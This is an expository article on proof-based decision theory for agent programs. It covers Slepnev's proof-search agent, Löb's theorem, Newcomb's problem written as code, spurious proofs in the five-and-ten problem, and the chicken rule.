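# Proof-Based Decision Theory and Newcomb-Type Problems

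## Choosing by proving what follows from one's own action

Proof-based decision theory is a formal account of choice for agents that are computer programs. Given its own code and a description of its situation, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if my program outputs this action, the result is that utility", where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. It then takes the action with the highest proven utility. The theory grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong in 2009 and 2010, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later took it up. Researchers test it mainly on puzzles named after Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor or a copy of the agent does something that matches the agent's choice, although the choice does not cause it.

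Nobody proposes to run the theory on real problems. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Vladimir Slepnev asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost", and sets aside modelling human choice and building efficient AI.

Proof-based decision theory addresses an old problem about how an agent should reason about actions it will not take. Decision theory tells an agent to compare what would happen under each of its available actions. But as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a deterministic program in a deterministic world will output exactly one action. Given its code, the program cannot output any of the other "available" actions, and supposing that it does is like supposing that seven is even. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein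 (2015) call such a supposition a counterpossible, a term from philosophy. People seem to handle some counterpossibles well. For example, they can describe how Internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check). That description would still seem right after someone had proved that P and NP differ, although ordinary logic does not support that impression.

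Two theories dominate the philosophical literature. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would cause and holds fixed everything the action does not affect. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act a as Σ P(K)·u(a, K), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about might depend on its action.

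Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action a by the expected utility conditional on the agent taking it, Σ u·P(u | a), where the sum is over the possible utilities u. An action therefore counts as good if learning that the agent took it would be good news.

Neither formula specifies how to handle an agent that has its own source code. If the agent can work out that it will not take a, then P(a) is zero and EDT's conditional probability is undefined. Adding a little randomness makes the probability defined but can make EDT's recommendation wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has a fault and ought to pay for a reset, so EDT counts the cost of the reset against the action. CDT avoids this by disconnecting the action from its causes and setting its value directly,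 a method the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal diagrams. However, an accurate description of a machine contains transistors and no item called "the action", and CDT does not specify which connections to cut.

Proof-based decision theory interprets "if I did a, x would happen" to mean that a formal system can prove x from the premise that the agent does a.

### Two programs and a search

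*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) introduces the setting. An agent program, A(), takes no input and returns an action. A world program, U(), describes the decision problem, calls A(), and returns a utility. Both programs are deterministic, and A() has access to the code of both. A() also has a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. T is usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs and their runs because one can code them as numbers.

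Slepnev's slides contain about the smallest decision problem there could be. Someone asks whether you would like some chocolate; if you say yes you get it, and if you say no you don't. As a world program, with chocolate worth 1:

```
def U():
    return 1 if A() == "yes" else 0
```

The agent looks for theorems of the form "A()=a → U()=u", which will go by the name of action conditionals. In pseudocode:

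```
def A():
    best_a, best_u = "no", -infinity
    for proof in all proofs in T up to length L:
        if proof ends in "A()=a → U()=u" and u > best_u:
            best_a, best_u = a, u
    return best_a
```

T proves "A()=yes → U()=1" and "A()=no → U()=0" in a few steps from the code of U(), without using any facts about how A() works. The agent finds both and returns "yes". If it finds no action conditional, it returns a default, here "no". When a reader asked about this case, Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

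The same reader worried that the program might never halt, since U() calls A() and A() searches for proofs about U(). It does halt, because A() never runs U() and only checks a finite list of proofs, up to length L. If A() tried to simulate U() instead, it would have to simulate itself simulating U(), and so on without end.

Several commenters asked why the agent needs proofs when it could replace the call to A() by "yes", run U(), replace it by "no", run U() again, and keep the better answer. This works just as well for the chocolate problem, and Slepnev conceded that proof search gains little in such cases. Proofs help when the world also contains a second program that always gives the same output as A() but has quite different code. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, stresses that U() has no parameters. If the code of A() is written out wherever U() calls it, the result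 is a constant program with a fixed output and no part labeled "the agent's choice". The outcome depends on the agent through the second program too, and substituting at the visible calls misses this dependence, but a proof that the two programs agree reveals it. Nesov therefore holds that the problem should leave the dependence of the world on the action unstated and that the agent should infer it.

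He also answers the objection that a program with a fixed output has nothing to control. The agent usually cannot infer in advance whether "A()=yes" is true, but its output determines whether it is. By returning yes, the agent makes the statement true, along with everything that T derives from it.

Throughout, U() may depend on A() only through what A() returns. If the world also depends on the agent's source code or on how many steps it computes, "all bets are off," as Slepnev put it, because for any program, someone could write a world that penalizes that program specifically.

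### What the arrow means

The arrow in an action conditional is material implication. "P → Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and true otherwise. So it is true whenever P is false, whether Q is true or false.

This connection is weak, as an example in a comment under Slepnev's post shows. Let U() return 1000 if A()=1 and 5 otherwise, and suppose the agent in fact returns 2. Then "A()=2 → U()=5" is true, and "A()=1 → U()=1" is also true because A()=1 is false. An agent that acted on these two truths would prefer 5 to 1 and return 2, which makes both of them true. A perfectly truthful source of information could therefore lead the agent to lose 995 units of utility. For this reason, the agent requires implications to be proved, not just true. A reply in the same thread called the gap between truth and provability "the heart of decision theory", and that description fits this theory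 well.

Proof has its own weakness, which logicians call explosion, in which a contradiction implies every statement. If T proves that A() does not return a, then adding "A()=a" gives a contradiction, so T proves "A()=a → U()=u" for every u. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a program whose only instruction is to return Low. The possible actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. Suppose someone outside the program uses the proof search to find its best action. It is easy to prove from the code that the program does not return Med, so "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3" is a theorem, and a search that happens to try Med before High will name Med as the best action. Soares and Fallenstein question whether such a program is an agent at all, any more than a rock with the word "Low" on it. That may be the right response to this example, but a real agent that could prove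 which actions it will not take would find the same kind of worthless conditionals about itself.

### Why knowing its own code does not wreck the agent

A() has to mention A() in the statements it looks for, which sounds circular. It is a standard construction. The English instruction

*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

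produces a copy of itself, and a computer program can get hold of its own code by the same trick, which programmers call quining. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that it always works. For sentences of arithmetic the Diagonal Lemma does the same job.

Although the agent can reason about its complete source code, it does not prove that it will say yes to the chocolate, conclude that it will not say no, and then prove by explosion that saying no yields a utility of 42. Slepnev explains that such an agent would say no, since 42 is more than 1, and T would then have proved something false. A commenter spelled the argument out. Let x be the action the agent returns and y some other action, and suppose the search finds two different utilities for y. Then T proves that A() does not return y, and with a few more steps it proves that y leads to a utility higher than anything found for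 x. The agent picks the highest utility it finds, so it would have returned y. Since it returned x, the search finds at most one utility for y. It also finds only one for x, because "A()=x" is true and the conditional therefore has to give the real utility. In the chocolate problem, the search therefore finds only the two obvious conditionals, and the agent says yes. The argument requires a length limit that leaves room for those few extra steps.

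The argument needs T to be trustworthy. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation; it is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger demand. A second chocolate problem from Slepnev's slides shows what soundness does. This time saying no gets you the chocolate, and the agent follows a simpler rule: say yes if T proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, otherwise say no. Slepnev gives the result without the steps, which are these. Since yes never leads to chocolate here, the conditional "if I say yes, I get chocolate" is equivalent to "I do not say yes". The agent therefore says yes exactly when T proves that it does not. If T is sound there can be no such proof, for the agent would at once make it false. So the agent says no, and gets its chocolate. Note that "if I say yes, I get chocolate" is now a true statement, its first half being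 false, and that T does not prove it. (Slepnev assumes only that PA is consistent, which is enough in this case.)

A reader of the 2010 post asked whether the agent could go through the argument about x and y itself, since the argument is short and seems to use only the agent's code. The agent would then prove in a few lines that it will not return y, and so set off the explosion after all. The obstacle is that the argument assumes T is consistent, and T cannot prove its own consistency, because of a theorem on which much of the theory depends.

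Write □S for "S has a proof in T". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves "□S → S", then T proves S. So even if T is sound, it proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. Let S be "2+2=5". Because S is false, "□S → S" is equivalent to "T does not prove S". If T could prove this, it would also prove 2+2=5. Hence a consistent T does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *An Introduction to Loeb's Theorem in MIRI Research* gives this derivation.

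Löb's theorem can also be used constructively. Patrick LaVictoire explains, in the technical note announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that MIRI is interested in the theorem because of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. As an invented example, let A() search through all proofs in T, with no length limit, and return 1 as soon as it finds a proof of "A()=1". T can prove from the code that if "A()=1" has a proof, then A() finds it and returns 1. This is "□S → S", where S is "A()=1". By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves "A()=1", so the search succeeds and the program returns 1. The claim about the agent is true because it is provable. Cooperation between programs can arise in this way, and so can spurious proofs, which make an agent reject a good action only because it does not take it.

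### What the refused action would have brought

The agent in the first chocolate problem proves "A()=no → U()=0" and acts on it, but this doesn't establish that it would have got nothing had it said no. According to the comment with the 1000 and the 5, Slepnev's argument shows that the conditional about the action taken is correct, and shows nothing comparable about the action refused. For the refused action, "would have" has no clear meaning beyond "the search found this theorem". Nesov accepts this. The worlds that the agent compares look consistent only because the agent cannot prove which of them are impossible.

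A commenter named torekp objected that this approach complicates something simple. Physical laws already support counterfactuals. For example, doubling the temperature of a gas at constant volume would double its pressure, whether or not anyone does it. In torekp's view, what a person could do depends on such physical possibilities, and logical suppositions should at most supplement them. The reply was that physical counterfactuals change the agent in only one place. An agent that reasons this way when facing an exact copy of itself has to imagine acting differently while the copy stays the same, which is impossible. Defenders of CDT dispute that this is a defect. Torekp is right, though, that people rarely deduce consequences from axioms when they decide, and the proof-based agent doesn't model how they decide without doing so.

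### Updateless decision theory, and the names

Before the proof-search approach, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described a program S with access to its own source code and to a string X of all its memories and sensory data. If S returns Y rather than Z on input X, every program that calls S will receive Y. Dai calls the effects of this the computational consequences. The logical consequences also include effects through programs that never call S but use another routine logically tied to it, such as one that always returns the first bit of whatever S returns. S should choose the output with the best consequences of both sorts. Since no real reasoner knows all the logical consequences of anything, Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that assigns probabilities to them, but does not specify how it works. S does not first update its probabilities on X, which gave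 the theory its later name, updateless decision theory (UDT). In its developed form, UDT chooses the policy whose adoption has the best logical consequences, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

Slepnev's search replaces the intuition subroutine with something definite, but the agent can handle only what it can prove. The obstacles Soares and Fallenstein name include chance events and worlds in which other agents search for proofs about this one. A commenter on the 2010 post tried to relax the requirement by letting the agent prove conditionals with an extra unproven assumption X, "X and A()=a → U()=u", and giving less weight to longer assumptions. Slepnev saw at once that X could simply be "false", a very short assumption from which the agent could prove any utility by explosion.

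The length limit L is also awkward. Because A() halts, PA can retrace its whole run and prove what it returns, so worthless conditionals about the refused actions are still theorems, but their proofs are too long for the search to find. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) calls L a "magic constant", since nothing in the world program determines its value. He replaces the limited search with a proof oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a statement has a proof of any length, and adds what became known as the chicken rule: if T proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it at once. When the agent uses an oracle, PA can no longer always retrace the run, and proving something false about the agent need not make PA inconsistent. Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" at this step of his proof and changed it to "unsound" after a reader named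 Misha objected.

Soares and Fallenstein also assume an oracle. Their agent goes through a finite list of outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that PA proves to yield the outcome it is considering. This version has no 42 to fall back on, so the argument that protects the agent differs slightly. If PA proved that the agent does not take a, it would also prove that a yields the best outcome on the list. The agent would then return either a, which is impossible, or another action that PA proves to yield the best outcome, which does no harm. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains a third form of the theory, which rewrites the agent and the world as formulas of provability logic, where □ is a symbol of the language and a computer can decide what is a theorem. According to Slepnev, the versions with an oracle, with arithmetic and with provability logic are equivalent,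 and the version with a length limit is "almost" equivalent to them.

The idea has gone by several names. In 2010 Slepnev claimed credit only for the specific formalisation. He traced the idea to Nesov's "ambient control", which he traced to Dai's UDT, and UDT in turn to the timeless decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. Nesov proposed "ambient decision theory", which did not catch on. Soares and Fallenstein call it "proof-based UDT" in both their papers, and the version in provability logic became known as MUDT, for modal UDT. Abram Demski, in *Troll Bridge* (2019), prefers "proof-based decision theory" because the theory "isn't centrally a UDT". The two papers support this, since the algorithm searches over policies in the first and over actions in the second but is otherwise nearly the same. Demski thinks "modal decision theory" would also do, but the modal operator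 means "provable", so one may as well say "proof". He adds that the theory is closer to EDT than to UDT because, like EDT, it adds the action to what the agent knows and evaluates the world on that assumption.

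## Newcomb's problem written as a program

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick presented a problem on which CDT and EDT give opposite advice. He named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already made a forecast of this choice. If it expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four combinations:

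| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But EDT calculates expected utility using probabilities conditional on the act. If the predictor is right with probability r, EDT values one-boxing at r × 1,000,000 and two-boxing at r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected utility when r exceeds 0.5005. Nozick returned to the puzzle in 1974 and again in 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

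### Two theorems from the code

Slepnev used Newcomb's problem as his example when he introduced the proof-searching agent in 2010, and again in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Apart from layout, the later version of the world program is:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

Action 1 is taking only the opaque box, and action 2 is taking both boxes. U() calls A() twice. The first call is the prediction, which determines what goes into the opaque box, and the second is the choice.

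The predictor here has a copy of the agent program and runs it, so it needs no strange powers. It is also never wrong, whereas Nozick's predictor is only reliable. Two-boxers have little reason to object to this change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view, which it credits to Howard Sobel, that making the prediction certain does not change the character of the problem and that two-boxing is still right.

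To derive the first action conditional, suppose A()=1. Then the condition in the line for box2 holds, so box2 is 1,000,000. The condition in the last line is the same one, so U() returns box2. Hence T proves

A()=1 → U()=1,000,000.

Now suppose A()=2. The condition fails in both places. Box2 is 0, and U() returns 1,000 + 0. Hence T proves

A()=2 → U()=1,000.

As in the chocolate problem, the derivations don't use any details of how A() works, but they do use the fact that a deterministic program without input returns the same output each time it runs. The agent finds both theorems and, if T is sound, finds no proof of a different payoff for either action. Since 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, it returns 1. Both calls to A() then return 1, the opaque box is full, and U() returns 1,000,000.

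The largest sum in Nozick's table, 1,001,000 for taking both boxes with the million inside, plays no part in the agent's reasoning. Slepnev doesn't comment on this, but it follows from the code. U() would return 1,001,000 only if the first call to A() returned 1 and the second returned 2. But T can prove that U() returns either 1,000,000 or 1,000, because A() either outputs 1 or does not. So the agent never has to dismiss the 1,001,000 outcome as too unlikely to count, because none of its theorems include it.

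A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* tried to put the decision into axioms. With the actions numbered as above, the first axiom states that A is 1 or 2. The second states that either A=1 and the payoff is 1,000,000, or A=2 and the payoff is 1,000. The third states that if two action conditionals are true, the agent does not take the action with the smaller payoff. It follows that A is not 2, so A is 1. A reply pointed out that these axioms contradict each other, although they look like a shorter version of the agent's own reasoning. For example, once "A is not 2" is a theorem, "if A=2, the payoff is 2,000,000" is true because its premise is false. The third axiom then also gives "A is not 1".

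The reply concluded that the axioms an agent reasons from should not include rules that lead from arguments to actions. T contains the source code of A(), but that code makes the agent act on conditionals that T *proves*, while the third axiom is about conditionals that are *true*. By Löb's theorem, T cannot in general infer S from "T proves S", which prevents the contradiction.

### The thousand dollars that nobody receives

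The agent one-boxes, so "U()=1,000" is false. It contradicts what the code of the two programs computes, just as "2+2=5" contradicts arithmetic. Yet the agent proved that two-boxing would imply "U()=1,000", and it one-boxed partly because of that proof.

Nesov uses this case in *Controlling Constant Programs*, arguing that the impossible consequence looks to the agent like an ordinary description of a world in which the predictor foresaw two-boxing, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent would find this description contradictory only if it also proved a conflicting statement, such as that two-boxing leads to $2,000, and its search finds no such statement.

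Nesov calls the pair of theorems, taken as one statement, a "moral argument" for one-boxing, although the half about two-boxing is vacuous.

Because Nesov's agent derives the consequences of its actions by proof, posing a decision problem to it requires only a definition of the actual world and its utility. The values of the other "possible" worlds follow from the proofs. Nozick's table, by contrast, needs an amount in every cell, including cells that a perfect predictor rules out.

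### Where the dominance argument parts from the proof

A causal theorist starts from the fact that the predictor has finished its work. The box is full or empty, and nothing the agent now does can alter that. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full. In the formula for CDT, the hypotheses K are then "full" and "empty", and the values are

- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

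Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. The agent need not even form an opinion about the predictor.

Applied to Slepnev's program, this argument begins by supposing that box2 is 1,000,000, which is consistent with T. It then compares A()=1 with A()=2 under that supposition. But from the line that fills the opaque box, T proves that box2 is 1,000,000 only if A()=1, so "the box is full and A()=2" is a contradiction in T. CDT can still make the comparison because it holds the result of the first call to A() fixed and varies the second. In the proof, both calls stand for the same number, so the supposed action determines both the content of the box and the final payment.

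Nesov wrote out the version of the problem that invites the causal reading. In it the choice is a parameter:

```
def W(action):
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if action == 1 else 1000 + box2
```

(Nesov's version replaces the remaining call to A() with a separate program.) Anyone who looks at W will vary the parameter, leave the remaining call to A() fixed, and conclude that action 2 is worth $1,000 more. But the actual problem is W(A()), which is the same as U(). This is why Nesov wants the problem stated without a parameter.

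In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis, who defended two-boxing, traced the dispute to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on the indicative conditional that if I take one box, I will be a millionaire, while two-boxers rely on the counterfactual that if I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both. Lewis excludes counterfactuals that "back-track", meaning those that reason from the act to a different past that would have led up to it. T's derivation of an empty box from "A()=2" back-tracks in this sense. The action conditional therefore belongs with the one-boxer's indicative, although it rests on proof rather than on confidence in the predictor.

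CDT has not necessarily made a logical mistake. The agent returns 1, so on either theory the supposition that it returns 2 is what Soares and Fallenstein call a counterpossible. CDT can use the supposition because it treats the second call's output as independent of the first's, and the proof-based agent can use it because it cannot prove it false. A causal theorist may say that the act is the right place to break the link between the calls, because the act is what the agent controls. But U() contains two calls to the same program, which differ only in how U() uses their outputs, so applying CDT requires specifying which call is the act, whereas the proof search does not.

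### A disposition or an act

One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so clever. Lewis answers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". There was no million to take for anyone the predictor expected to two-box. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's moral that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make the irrational rich. Chloe, the two-boxer in *Riches and Rationality*, makes the same complaint about the one-boxer Erica, who "had more money in front of" her.

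The same reply applies to the program. U() pays a million to every agent program that returns 1. That is a reason to write such a program, or to become, before the predictor arrives, the sort of person who one-boxes, but it doesn't settle which act is rational once the box is full or empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theorist who holds that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box.

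Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, argues for the distinction with a story adapted from Derek Parfit. Tom is disposed to carry out his threats at any cost. His neighbour Joe takes a pill that makes him just as visibly disposed to ignore threats at any cost, so Tom leaves him alone. One day a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten Joe with a bomb. Joe ignores him and the bomb goes off. Chappell says the disposition was good to acquire but disastrous to act on. Likewise, a two-boxer would like to have had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her, but then to take both boxes anyway.

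That last wish can't be satisfied in Slepnev's program, because A() would have to return 1 when the predictor calls it and 2 when the choice comes, and A() has only one output. Joe's story depends on a glitch that separates the disposition from the situation it was meant for, and no line of U() allows for such a glitch. A commenter on Chappell's post set aside its other example, a demon who tortures people for being rational, because the demon responds to the agent's reasoning and not to its action. U() depends only on the action, so an agent that one-boxed would collect the million however bad its reasoning was.

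All this meets the charge that the program rewards something other than the act. I don't think it touches Lewis, though. -->

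## The choice between five and ten dollars, and proofs that make themselves true

In Newcomb's problem the agent takes one box because its search turns up two theorems from the code and nothing that conflicts with them. A much easier problem shows what can happen when the search turns up something else first. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. Let A()=1 mean taking the five and A()=2 taking the ten:

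```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

Everyone agrees that the agent should take the ten dollars. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, uses the problem to show how hard it is to formalise even this choice. T proves "A()=1 → U()=5" and "A()=2 → U()=10" in a few steps. But T may also prove other action conditionals, and an agent that acts on one of those can end up taking the five dollars.

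*Decision Theories*, a 2012 introduction on LessWrong, compares a good and a bad chain of reasoning. With the amounts used here, the agent in the good chain proves that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, so it takes the ten. In the bad chain, the agent first proves that it takes the five. It follows by explosion that taking the ten yields 0, so the agent takes the five.

The bad chain contains no logical error. The agent acts on the conditional "A()=2 → U()=0" by taking the five, which makes "A()=2" false and the conditional therefore true. A proof is spurious when the agent makes its conditional true in this way, which can happen only with an action the agent refuses. If T is sound, any conditional it proves about the action taken gives the real utility.

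This shows only that the bad chain is consistent. Whether T contains such a proof depends on the agent's program. Slepnev's original agent has some protection, because it finishes its search before acting and then chooses the action with the highest utility it has found. If it found "A()=2 → U()=0" and the length limit were large enough, it would also find "A()=2 → U()=10" and take the ten. An agent that uses the first conditional it finds about each action has no such protection.

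### Deriving the bad proof

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when an agent of this second kind goes wrong. For each action, it runs through a list of possible utilities in a fixed order and asks a proof oracle about each:

```
def A():
    for a in [1, 2]:
        for u in order[a]:
            if T proves "A()=a → U()=u":
                found[a] = u
                break
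    return the a with the highest found[a]
```

Suppose that order[1] begins with 5 and order[2] begins with 0. Write S for "A()=1", and □S for "T proves S". Adapted to this program, Benson-Tilsen's derivation runs:

1. T proves "A()=1 → U()=5" from the code of U().
2. T can check that proof, so T also proves that the proof exists. Since the agent asks about 5 first for action 1, T proves "found[1] = 5".
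3. T proves "□S → □(A()≠2)", because a program that returns 1 does not return 2.
4. T proves "□S → □(A()=2 → U()=0)", by explosion.
5. T proves "□S → found[2] = 0", because the agent asks about 0 first for action 2.
6. T proves "□S → A()=1", because 5 is more than 0. This is "□S → S".
7. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

Lines 3 to 6 only describe what would follow if S had a proof, but by Löb's theorem S does have one. So "A()=1" is a theorem, and therefore so is "A()=2 → U()=0". The oracle then answers yes to the agent's first question about the ten, so the agent records 0 for the ten and takes the five.

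Lines 2 and 5 need the search order because a proof can exist without the agent acting on it. To infer from a proof's existence that the agent acts on it, T must be able to prove what the agent checks first. If order[2] began with 10, the agent would record 10 for the second bill at its first check and take the ten. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the derivation worked for every order, T could prove "A()=2" in the same way and contradict itself.

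The derivation never uses the true value of the second bill, so with this search order the agent would refuse a million dollars just as it refuses ten. Benson-Tilsen's general result covers any finite number of actions. For each action, the agent records either the first utility on its list or the true utility. One action dominates another if its true utility and its first-listed utility are both higher than the other's first-listed utility. The agent never takes a dominated action, however high that action's true utility.

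Spurious proofs can arise without a special search order. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a long time for proofs of joint statements of the form "A()=1 → U()=x and A()=2 → U()=y". It takes the five if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the joint statement with x=5 and y=0. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the five, which makes both halves of P true, the second one vacuously. T can formalize this argument, so it proves "□P → P" and, by Löb's theorem, P. Given enough time to search, this agent therefore always takes the five.

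Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since this program takes the five if it finds a proof and takes the ten only by default. An agent that looked for short proofs first and then took the better action would take the ten.

### Why short proofs are not always honest ones

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows that an agent cannot count on an honest proof being shorter than a spurious one, even though the honest proof only has to show what U() returns. The agent in the example receives a proof as input from a second program, Q(). If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

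Let X be the statement that the agent gets 5 if it returns 1 and at most 5 if it returns anything else. Q() goes through all proofs until it finds one of X. Slepnev needs Q() because a proof cannot be long enough to contain statements about a program that takes that same proof as input. If X has a proof, Q() finds it, the agent accepts it, returns 1 and gets 5, and X is true. So T proves "□X → X", and Löb's theorem gives a proof of X. This proof is valid, so it passes the agent's check. A source of mathematical advice can therefore be truthful and still lead the agent to choose badly.

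The same thing could happen without anyone designing it. Suppose the branch of U() that returns 10 first runs a long, complicated calculation. A genuine proof about the ten has to work through that calculation, while a spurious proof can ignore the branch and stay about as short as before. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then take the five. Slepnev adds that if the long branch returned 0 instead, the same agent might take the five because of a spurious proof, and that choice would be correct.

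A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested counting a conditional as silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its first half or proving its second half outright. Slepnev replied that this test fails because one can alter a formal system to make chosen proofs longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges tests based on proof length with a world, similar to the troll bridge, in which one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not.

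Another quick remedy would forbid the agent from deducing anything about its own output. *Decision Theories* rejects this because a statement that seems to be only about numbers can encode a claim about what the agent returns. No program can recognise every such encoding.

### Playing chicken

Nesov's remedy is to prevent the refutation that a spurious proof depends on. He had worked out the rule by April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Later that year Slepnev combined this chicken rule with a proof oracle. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has three steps:

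1. If T proves "A()≠a" for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that T proves "A()=a → U()=u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found.

Slepnev proves two lemmas about this agent in Newcomb's problem, where action 1 is taking only the opaque box. The first is that "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000" can both be proved from the code of U().

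According to the second lemma, T proves no other utility for either action. Suppose T did prove "A()=1 → U()=42". Together with the first lemma, this would mean that if A()=1, U() returns both 42 and 1,000,000, so T would prove "A()≠1". Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, and T would have proved something false, which is impossible if T is sound. The same argument works for any other wrong number and for action 2. Step 2 therefore finds only the two correct conditionals, and the agent takes one box.

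The argument carries over to the two bills. If T proved "A()=2 → U()=0", it would also refute "A()=2", since it proves "A()=2 → U()=10". The agent would then take the ten at once, contrary to what T had proved. The seven-line derivation now fails at line 6. If T proves "A()=1", it also proves "A()≠2", and the chicken rule makes the agent take the ten, unless T has also refuted "A()=1". So T can no longer derive S from "□S".

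A sound T therefore cannot prove which action the agent will take. If it proved "A()=2", it would also prove "A()≠1", and the agent would return 1. If it proved "A()=1", the agent would return 2. T can still prove that the agent takes one bill or the other.

If T is sound, the two lemmas imply that the agent takes the ten. T cannot prove this, because the second lemma relies on T's soundness. Tracing the agent's run within T doesn't help either. To get past step 1, T would have to prove that "A()≠1" has no proof in T. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if T proved that some statement has no proof in T, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

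Since T refutes neither action, one can add either "A()=1" or "A()=2" to T without contradiction. Nesov at first thought this gave a general way to construct counterfactual worlds from any theory of the actual one, but then found it less interesting than he had hoped. One could get the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that T cannot analyse. But that would require finding every instance of the agent in the world, and anyone who could do so would already have solved the problem.

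### A length limit that depends on the proofs found

Another version of the agent needs neither an oracle nor a fixed length limit. It first searches until it has found a proof of some action conditional for each action. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs, and let f be a fast-growing function, such as f(L) = 10^L. The agent then looks through all proofs shorter than f(L) for one showing that A()≠a for some action a. If it finds one, it returns a. Otherwise it returns the action with the highest utility found in the first search.

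Suppose the first search ended with the spurious "A()=2 → U()=0". A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably larger than the length of U()'s source code. In a world this simple, 10^L then leaves plenty of room to prove "A()=2 → U()=10" and combine the two conditionals into "A()≠2". The second search finds this refutation, so the agent takes the ten, which means T has proved the false statement "A()≠2". If T is sound, the first search cannot have ended with the spurious conditional.

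The second search affects which proofs exist, rather than only checking the results of the first. The agent would falsify any short spurious proof, so a sound T has none. As with a fixed length limit, T still proves worthless conditionals about the refused five, such as "A()=1 → U()=100", but only by proofs that are too long to affect the choice. A limit of L+1 would probably also work in practice, but a genuine proof and a spurious one might then differ in length by only a few symbols, which would give little reason to call the shorter one natural. The limit of 10^L forces a wide gap between their lengths.

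This protection depends on how the world program is written. If the honest proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one, the refutation may lie beyond f(L), and the agent can fail. Two world programs that return the same number can therefore pose different problems for the agent. That seems acceptable, since a program whose only line is "return 10" offers no choice, even though it returns the same number as U() does when the agent takes the ten.

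### Asking about the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein leave out the separate chicken rule and rely on the order of the search, from the best outcome to the worst. For the two bills, their Algorithm 1 looks like this:

```
def A():
    for u in [10, 5, 0]:
        for a in [1, 2]:
            if T proves "A()=a → U()=u":
                return a
    return 1
```

The agent first asks the oracle whether T proves that taking the five yields 10. T also proves that taking the five yields 5, so together the two proofs would refute "A()=1". But the agent would then return 1, making the refutation false, so the oracle answers no. The agent next asks whether T proves that taking the ten yields 10. T does prove this, so the agent takes the ten.

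Soundness guarantees that the agent gets the utility in the conditional it acts on. The agent returns a while considering u only if T proves "A()=a → U()=u". Returning a makes the first half true, so if T is sound, U() returns u. The agent also has not overlooked an action with a provably better outcome, because it would have stopped at that outcome earlier. The guarantee does not cover the last line, which the agent reaches only if it finds no proof.

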